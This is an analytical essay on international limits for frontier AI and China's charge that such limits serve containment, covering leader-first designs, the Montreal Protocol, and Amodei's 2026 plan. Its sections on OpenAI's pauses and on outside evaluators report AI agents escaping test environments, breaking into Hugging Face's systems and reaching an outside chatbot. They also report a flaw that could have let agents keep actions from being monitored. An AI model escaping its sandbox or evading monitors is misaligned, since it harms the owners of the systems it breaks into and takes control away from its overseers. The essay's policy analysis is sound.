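# AI limits that bind the leaders first or everyone equally: can they answer the charge of containment?

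## The containment objection and the designs meant to answer it

Since about 2023, researchers, campaigners and a few AI companies have proposed that states agree to limit the most capable AI systems. They worry about engineered pandemics, military AI that upsets nuclear deterrence, and AI systems that escape human control. Such an agreement would do little without both the United States and China. The United States is currently the leading state, meaning that its developers have the most capable AI, and China is the main trailing state. Trailing states often respond to proposed limits with the containment objection, which is that safety is a pretext for keeping them behind.

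Suppose the American and Chinese governments had agreed that nobody would train a stronger model after 31 December 2025. Google would have stopped with Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests. DeepSeek, one of the best Chinese laboratories, would have stopped with DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores just under 145. Both companies would be bound from the same day, but Google would stay about nine points ahead for as long as the rule lasted, so a Chinese negotiator who signed would be accepting second place.

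Several proposals try to answer this objection, some by binding the leaders first, some by setting one cap for everyone, and some by giving the limit an end date. Whether any of them works depends on what the trailing state objects to.

### What the trailing state is complaining about

There are at least three separate complaints here, and a design can settle one while leaving the others alone.

The plainest objection is that the limit fixes today's ranking. The December 2025 rule names no country but still leaves the United States in front. After training stops, American firms could go on selling the better model and building it into weapons, laboratories and other software, so a constant gap in capability might well produce a growing gap in wealth and power. A trailing state needs to know whether it could obey every term of the agreement and still catch up.

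The containment objection also concerns the measures that accompany limits on AI, which deny a trailing state the chips and methods it would need to catch up. The United States already has such measures in force without any treaty. In November 2026 Washington moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Later that month, on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he argued that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against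 "dangerous" Chinese models, a statement that an official in Beijing who suspects containment can cite as evidence.

It is less clear how much the chip controls hurt. Bessent also remarked that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were building up their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Either way, chip controls add to the constraint of a cap, because a state that cannot get enough chips to train up to the cap cannot use its equal right to do so.

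The remaining complaint is that those who are ahead write the rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) illustrates this unintentionally. It considers an agreement between the NATO states and China, and imagines an outsider, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips to train right up to the limit. Finke wants members to have time to stay ahead of it, and so recommends that they be able to leave the agreement with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. China is inside this agreement and would benefit. But Finke assumes that those in front should remain there, and a government outside the agreement could fairly call that containment. Companies draft plans too. The one that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published in September 2026 began with American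 companies, and it drew a reply from Beijing.

A trailing state might find all three complaints justified and sign anyway. Finke points out that governments accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive, because they saw nuclear war as an unacceptable danger. That treaty also recognised five nuclear-armed states and required the other members to go without nuclear weapons. Enough fear can therefore make an inferior position acceptable, but only if the trailing state shares that fear. The objection may also be partly a bargaining position, in which case no design will satisfy it. If a rival answers a government's complaint and the government promptly raises a different one, that suggests it is bargaining.

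### Three devices and two ways to fail

A leader-first design binds the most advanced developers or states before anyone else. The leader stops or slows at an agreed point, and the others carry on until the limit reaches them too. This addresses the complaint that limits lock in the current ranking, since the trailing state can close the gap before it has to stop. Diffusion, the passing of methods and knowledge from the leader to the follower, would help it catch up. Diffusion happens through published papers, staff who change jobs, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The burden falls on the leader, and the size of that burden depends on the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the capability of a leader that has stopped, and on whether the follower stops when it arrives.

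An identical cap sets the same numerical or capability limit for every party. It is appealing because nobody can call the number itself discriminatory, whereas a ratio cap gives the parties different ceilings in a fixed proportion and so writes their ranking into the text. But an identical cap can still affect parties unequally. Finke notes that a cap on training compute leaves other sources of progress unrestricted, such as better data and algorithms. A leading state with stronger researchers could therefore pull further ahead under the cap, or a trailing state that uses compute more efficiently could overtake it.

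An expiry date is usually written as a sunset clause, which ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. The alternative is a relaxation condition, which, once met, raises or removes a limit. The condition could be scientific consensus that developers know how to control more advanced systems. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, and a date makes a trailing state's second place temporary rather than permanent. But in Finke's view, developers who expect no renewal can spend the waiting time preparing to speed up. If both sides do that, the one with more chips will be ahead when the limits end.

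All three devices can fail in the same two ways. Either the follower overtakes the leader, or the ranking freezes anyway.

The leader's worst case is a breakout, in which a party to the agreement secretly resumes prohibited development. The leader's protection is its response window, the time it has to act after a rival's breakout before the rival's advantage becomes decisive. A lead lengthens that window because the rival must first catch up. A design that lets the follower catch up under the agreement would therefore satisfy the follower but remove the extra time the leader has to respond.

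Freezing tends to be less obvious because the agreement's text may look even-handed. A leader-first sequence freezes the ranking if followers must stop slightly below the leader's level. An identical cap can do so when the leader passed the ceiling before signing and keeps its existing models. A sunset clause does so if the trailing state is pressured into renewing it every time.

### Why limits count calculations

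Many drafts limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The total is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run, so ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days use about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer therefore knows the figure before training starts, while nobody knows quite how capable the model will be until it exists. Inspectors can also look for data centres and electricity use far more easily than for a clever algorithm. Compute strongly affects how capable a model is, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats the gains from scaling it as the main lesson of the past decade in AI. The limit is also easy to relax, since the parties only have to raise the number.

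A model's training compute only loosely predicts its capability. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which scores 147 on Epoch's index, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which scores 150. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 145 and took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. A common cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have ruled out Grok 4 but let Moonshot increase its training compute more than twentyfold, so in practice a uniform cap can bind the leader first.

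### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This is the best-documented estimate of the gap. Finke's July 2026 paper also assumes about seven months, but it seems to take the number from Epoch, so the two are not independent estimates. The figure is a long-run average, based on models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from December 2025, and is weak evidence of the gap at the end of 2026.

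Newer figures measure related but different things. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch compared open models with closed ones, not one country with another. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that also puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier. On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could be as much as nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China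 narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A lag of four to nine months seems a fair estimate for now.

Measuring the lag in months can also be misleading. Epoch found that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier, or eight points on its index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the frontier moves faster, the same gap takes fewer months to cover, so a shrinking lag need not mean that the follower is getting closer.

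The usual estimate of the gap also measures only how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 separates this from the question of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. Only the second question matters for a leader thinking about stopping, and it is much harder to answer. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make the same point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If the leader slowed down, the homegrown part could keep growing, while some of the rest would have less to draw on. Lack of compute is a large handicap on the homegrown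 side. Epoch's newsletter reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

### Where the talks stand

Washington and Beijing are talking about AI, though hardly about caps, and at the start of December 2026 they had not agreed on a cap of any kind. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count. Trump's position has shifted. Just before the summit he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed, Naharnet reported in *Trump says China,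 US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later Trump said the two of them "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026), who quotes the remark in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that China's record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. Bessent named one substantive item, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. On 28 November Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

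Views in Beijing on the danger of AI may be shifting. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, cited by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the essay as only the journal's opinion, and it does not call for a slowdown.

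## Binding the leading developers first

The main difficulty with a leader-first design is deciding when the others must stop. Suppose the United States forbids its developers to train anything stronger than their best existing model, while Chinese developers carry on. The drafters could set a date, say a year later, when the limit starts to bind Chinese developers too. A date is easy to check, but Chinese developers may still be behind when it arrives, which would lock in the American lead, or they may already be ahead. The drafters could instead choose an event, such as the first Chinese model to match the best American one. This ties the limit to the gap itself, but somebody must then measure the gap, and Chinese developers who want more time have a good reason to do badly on the test.

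The agreement also needs to cover what happens if the follower refuses to be bound when its turn comes. The leader could resume training with a smaller lead, punish the follower, or keep to the limits alone. Finke expects the members of an agreement to press outsiders to join, and thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking them would probably count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes accepts as a ground for withdrawal. If so, the leader could withdraw when it risked being overtaken, which is what it fears most, but by then its rival would have nearly caught up.

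### Three ways to go first

A leader can restrain itself without anyone else's agreement. Followers have promised nothing, so they join only if they choose to, and they have no demand to refuse. The leader can also lift its limits just as easily.

A leader can also act together with its allies. Few American allies train frontier models, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A coalition that includes them can put pressure on those who refuse by withholding hardware. That protects the leader, but an official in Beijing would call it containment. Amodei's plan starts with companies, moves to democratic governments and ends with China. Companies can also form such a coalition among themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary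 pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach.

The remaining version is a treaty that everyone signs on the same day but that gives trailing states a grace period. Trailing states commit in writing before the leaders give anything up, so a state that will not accept a limit has to say so at that point. It can still break its word when the grace period ends. Governments have tried this version on a large scale to protect the ozone layer.

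### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s and 1980s chemists worked out that these gases destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries used most of the CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed to in September 1987, bound those countries first.

Article 5 of the protocol let a developing country delay the cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the CFCs and halons (related gases in fire extinguishers) on the original list, weighted by how much ozone each one destroys. The country had to be under that limit when it joined or at some point before 1999, and had to stay under it during the delay. The limit was generous for a populous country. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used some 340,000 tonnes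 a year, about as much as the whole United States used in 1986. It used far less, and from 1999 the treaty held developing countries to their average for 1995 to 1997.

The ten-year gap grew for some substances. At first the rich countries promised only to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they moved the rich countries' date to 1996 but kept 2010 for developing countries, so the gap for CFCs grew to fourteen years.

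| Substance | Rich countries stop | Article 5 countries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Halons | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride (a solvent) | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform (a solvent) | 1996 | 2015 |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide) | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs (a milder substitute for CFCs) | 2020 | 2030 |

There are exemptions for essential uses, and small amounts of HCFCs for servicing old equipment may continue for another ten years after each date.

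The delay alone did not persuade China and India, the two largest developing countries. They stayed out until the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in poorer ones. The donors offered $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London text also allows a developing country that does not get the promised money or technology to notify the other parties, who may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

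Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members later also had to stop importing goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Non-members that could show they were making the same cuts were exempt.

### What protected the countries that went first

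The fund and the delay brought the followers into the treaty but did little to protect the leaders. The trade ban protected them more, because a chemical company that moved its factory to a country outside the treaty could not sell the CFCs back to members. The per-person ceiling also helped by limiting how far developing countries could expand during the delay.

Washington also had a reason to go first whatever other countries did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and, even if no other country acted, bring benefits of roughly $1.4 trillion, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that this calculation largely explains why the United States supported the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol. American chemical companies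 also expected to sell the substitutes. A rival that kept making CFCs for a few more years gained some sales, but not a decisive military advantage.

Cheating was also hard to hide, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. The decline of one of them, CFC-11, slowed after 2012, and Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise in emissions to eastern China, where production should have ended years earlier.

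A cap on training compute could limit followers during a grace period, as the Montreal Protocol's 0.3-kilogram ceiling did for CFCs, although a follower could still advance while staying under the cap. A fixed end date is as easy to write for AI as for CFCs, but the grace period would have to be much shorter. The Protocol took more than fifteen months to enter into force, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. A ten-year grace period would be far too long, and even one year might be enough for a follower to overtake the leaders.

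Like the trade ban, chip export controls deny outsiders something they need. But a country could escape the CFC trade ban by joining the treaty, or just by making the cuts, whereas the United States applies its chip controls to China regardless of what China does about AI safety. The controls would work as Montreal's trade measures did only if signing an agreement lifted them, and Amodei's plan keeps them in place. Sharing chips or AI services could serve the same purpose as Montreal's fund.

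The self-interested reason to go first carries over only partly to AI. A developer that pauses to fix its safeguards lowers the chance of an accident in its own laboratory, which benefits the country around it even if nobody follows. But the pause doesn't protect the developer from an accident elsewhere or from a rival that uses the time to overtake it, and the developer has no substitute product to compensate. There is also no equivalent of sampling the air. A training run leaves traces in electricity use and chip purchases, but a foreign government can't interpret them from home with much confidence.

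The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also required industrial countries to cut first, and it set no targets for developing countries. It failed in the United States. On 25 July 1997, five months before the final negotiation, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution from Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set new limits for the United States without also setting scheduled limits for developing countries in the same compliance period. The senators argued that emissions in developing countries were rising fast and could pass those of industrial countries as early as 2015, so the exemption would undermine the treaty's purpose while American workers paid for the cuts. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998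 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Yet in 1988 the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0, even though it gave developing countries a ten-year delay. Montreal set those countries a ceiling from the first day and a schedule for their own cuts, while Kyoto offered only the prospect of later talks. An AI treaty that bound American developers and left China's obligations to a future conference would probably meet the Byrd-Hagel objection again, and more forcefully, because few senators saw the climate as a contest with one rival.

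### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

No government has yet tried any of the three versions on AI, but companies have tried the unilateral one. OpenAI did so twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that a model it was preparing, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

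This first slowdown did not stop new products. Altman said at the time that new models would still come soon and that the delay would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, about two weeks after the announcement.

The second pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network filters around its test environment and used it to reach a public chatbot outside. Software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run after two and a half hours. These details come from 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for Chinese state television. OpenAI published its account on 25 September and stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to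 pause again, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

Training resumed on 1 October, about six days after the announcement. In between, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI did not disclose the date until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for about three weeks an outsider relying on its public statements might have thought the pause was still in effect.

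OpenAI has never published a figure for what the September pause cost. In a post on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it had come "at a real competitive cost" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They used this to argue for shared rules, so that cautious labs are not left behind, but did not say who would enforce the rules or what would happen to a lab that broke them. The August post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 percent of the model use it watches. That expense is continuing, and is probably a better guide to what caution costs than six lost days.

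No rival appears to have stopped alongside OpenAI. The closest thing to a response came two months later, when Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei did not present this or Anthropic's other steps as a reply to OpenAI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports him saying that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and that no particular incident had caused it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. It moved more than 100 staff to safety work, and Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as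 Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

The American government opposed slowing down. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). When OpenAI stopped training later that month, Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China. From Beijing, the United States did not appear to have slowed at all, since one of its companies had stopped for less than a week while the others carried on.

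### Whether going first proves good faith

The main argument for going first is that it shows sincerity, since the United States would not accept limits on AI before China did if they were a trick to hold China back. Amodei makes a related argument about companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A firm that adopts a safe practice attracts recruits and customers who care about it, and competitors then copy the practice to win them back. He says this works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others. This mechanism is mostly missing between governments, since Chinese engineers do not choose between Washington and Beijing the way a graduate chooses between Anthropic and OpenAI. Going first would therefore serve mainly as a signal of sincerity, and Amodei weakens that signal by writing in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states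 to build AI first". A reader in Beijing could fairly conclude that the United States would restrain itself only while China stayed behind.

The main reply is that a pause is easy to reverse. A leader that is months ahead can stop for several weeks without losing first place. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes sinking costs, or giving up something that cannot be recovered, from tying one's hands, or making it damaging to back out later. A pause sinks costs every day it lasts but does not tie the leader's hands. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) adds that a gesture builds trust only if a state planning to exploit the other side would lose too much by making it.

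An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. A sincere leader values a working agreement at 12 and loses 1 for each month it pauses. An insincere leader, which hopes to lure its rival into stopping and then resume, also values success at 12, but it loses 3 a month because it cares more about its lead. The insincere leader will pause for up to four months, since 4 × 3 = 12, and the sincere one for up to twelve. The rival can therefore tell which of them it faces only if the pause lasts more than four months. In a six-day pause, the insincere leader would lose only about 0.6, far less than the 12 it hopes to gain. If the trick were worth 40 to the insincere leader, it would hold out for more than thirteen months, and no pause the sincere leader was willing to make could distinguish the two.

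By the first set of estimates, the American lead is four to nine months, so a four-month pause would use up between just under half of it and all of it. A pause long enough to convince China would be about long enough for China to catch up. This seems to me the hardest problem for the unilateral version, and better public relations would not fix it.

The reception of OpenAI's pauses fits the theory. 刘 (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes online critics who asked what evidence outsiders would ever see that the company had met its own safety bar. One suspected that labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since a safety pause and a failed run look alike from outside. Experts interviewed by a Russian business radio station for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*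 (2026) doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time and suspected a publicity move. The Chinese state television report on the September pause was more neutral, but its headline led with a string of loss-of-control incidents. It presented the pause as a company dealing with an accident, which is a fair description, rather than as a concession.

Going first has a mixed record in arms control. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, having gained little. Gorbachev did better in December 1988 when he announced a cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal of tank divisions from Eastern Europe, because bringing an army back takes far longer than resuming nuclear tests. Unilateral steps can also work quickly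 when both sides already want the result. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty.

Biological weapons are a worse precedent for binding the leader first. In 1969 President Nixon gave up the American programme before any treaty required it, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on to build a much larger programme in secret. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were only hiding their work better. The United States had largely kept its promise, but it failed to convince those running the Soviet programme because they had no way to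 check.

For AI, this suggests that what outsiders can check matters more than how long a pause lasts. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies the idea of costly signals to AI and adds a category called instalment costs, which the sender has to keep paying. OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring overhead would qualify if a rival could observe it. Anthropic has gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. They could at least confirm that a pause was real, though a Chinese official would have to trust American evaluators, and access can leave questions unanswered. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two American safety organisations, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting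 its production safeguards, and the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

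## How China answered a plan that began with American companies

The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic were the first step of a longer plan, which Amodei set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. In January he had still thought that slowing AI was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already asked the American government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

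Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the danger would fall a great deal if slowing down gained even a year or two and developers used that time to make models behave as intended.

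### The plan and its China clause

In the first step, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its systems to check its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei would prefer a law, which would also bind unwilling companies, but because laws take time he wants companies to start talking now, with limited exemptions from competition law. In the third step, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He added that the steps did not have to come strictly in this order.

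This looks like a leader-first design, but Amodei attached a condition meant to keep American companies from slowing down so much that they lose their lead. Any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, a phrase quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If Chinese developers were seven months behind, American companies could slow down by at most seven months in total, and if the Chinese made up two of those months by themselves, the allowance would fall to five.

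Amodei therefore wants to protect the lead while companies slow down. He asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands, pursue smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. He also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, and better security to protect the weights of American models from theft. The Chinese translation by Radio France Internationale, reprinted in 阿波罗新闻网's *他存心置北京于死地* (2026), includes his forecast that these measures, if enforced well, would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He believed they would also make cooperation with China easier by giving democracies more bargaining power, though he acknowledged that some readers might expect the opposite.

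For the agreement with China itself he described four levels, from easiest to hardest:

1. A ban on certain plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons with AI. He thought this quite likely, since a biological attack would hurt everyone.
2. Tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before either side releases a model, perhaps through a global standards body. The difficulty is that a state could secretly use an untested model, for instance in its armed forces.
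3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Going from extremely fast to somewhat fast would cost each side little strategically, he argued, and might make both much safer.
4. A general slowdown or pause. He supported proposing one but did not expect it soon, because a state that cheated could change the balance of power.

Amodei compared the third level to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missiles while each kept its deterrent. The comparison fits a speed limit between equals better than it fits his plan, because he wanted any global slowdown, at least in the short term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. In 1972 neither side needed to be ahead, since each could already destroy the other, and the first SALT agreement left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States.

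### What Beijing said, and what the newspapers said

Two ministries had replied by Monday. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". The state-owned Global Times carried the remark, and Stan (2026) reported it in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan observed that the ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

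The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told a press conference the same day that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI and serve nobody's interests, and he called on all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. The quoted words come from the Global Times' English version of his remarks, which Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, prints without quotation marks. Guo was responding to American talk of slowing down in general, and he mentioned neither chips nor the American lead in the remarks Qi reports.

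A stronger foreign ministry statement also circulated alongside the essay, but it was a response to a question about an Anthropic report on alleged activities linked to China. The Chinese news site Guancha quoted the statement in 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). In it, the spokesperson Mao Ning opposed distorting the facts to attack and smear China. Mao spoke on 11 September, the day before the essay appeared, so Beijing was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Amodei published his plan.

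Everything else came from commentators, some of whom work for state institutions but none of whom spoke for the government. They raised all three complaints that trailing states make about limits: that the limits keep the current ranking in place, that chip controls come with them, and that the leaders write the rules.

The most common complaint was that the plan would freeze the existing ranking. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that the proposal was inappropriate, groundless and hostile, partly because Amodei openly sought to widen the American lead. Guancha objected in its commentary that a global slowdown would have to protect that lead first. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi interviewed two days later, thought American firms had become nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said, and predicted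 that no company would really slow. OpenAI had already slowed part of its training in August, and it paused again nine days after Ma's remark. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. The commerce ministry's phrase about "technological hegemony" fits this complaint best, although it is broad enough to include the chip controls.

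Xiang also raised the second complaint. He saw a contradiction in Amodei's wanting to restrict China's chips, computing power and models while accepting that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation. Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy under the commerce ministry, said that zero-sum thinking was splitting the global AI supply chain, and that the United States always assumed others would do to it what it would do to them.

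Some Chinese experts objected to who would write the rules because they were suspicious of Anthropic. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's. Liu Shaoshan, who leads work on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) at a Shenzhen institute, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". If Liu is right, Chinese officials have little reason to treat a standard drafted by Anthropic and its American rivals as a private safety measure.

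Some Western critics had similar suspicions. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urged readers to take the warning seriously, but not to use it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for Trump, said OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down by themselves if they thought their models were dangerous.

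### Which part of the plan drew the fire

None of the Chinese speakers objected to American companies going first or to outside evaluators. Guancha's commentary came closest to attacking the sequence. It puts "democratic countries" in quotation marks and adds "so-called", a sign of irritation with a second step that leaves China out. The stated aim of keeping a lead provoked much more anger than the sequence did, and the chip controls provoked the second most. The two are hard to separate because Amodei justified the controls as a way to keep the lead, and critics such as Xiang cited the controls as proof that he was serious about keeping it.

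China had objected to chip controls and exclusive groups of countries long before Amodei wrote. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published in October 2023, says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Amodei's plan, with a democratic group in its second step and chip controls to support it, conflicted with nearly all of this. The replies of September 2026 may therefore reflect a settled Chinese position more than officials' assessment of this particular plan.

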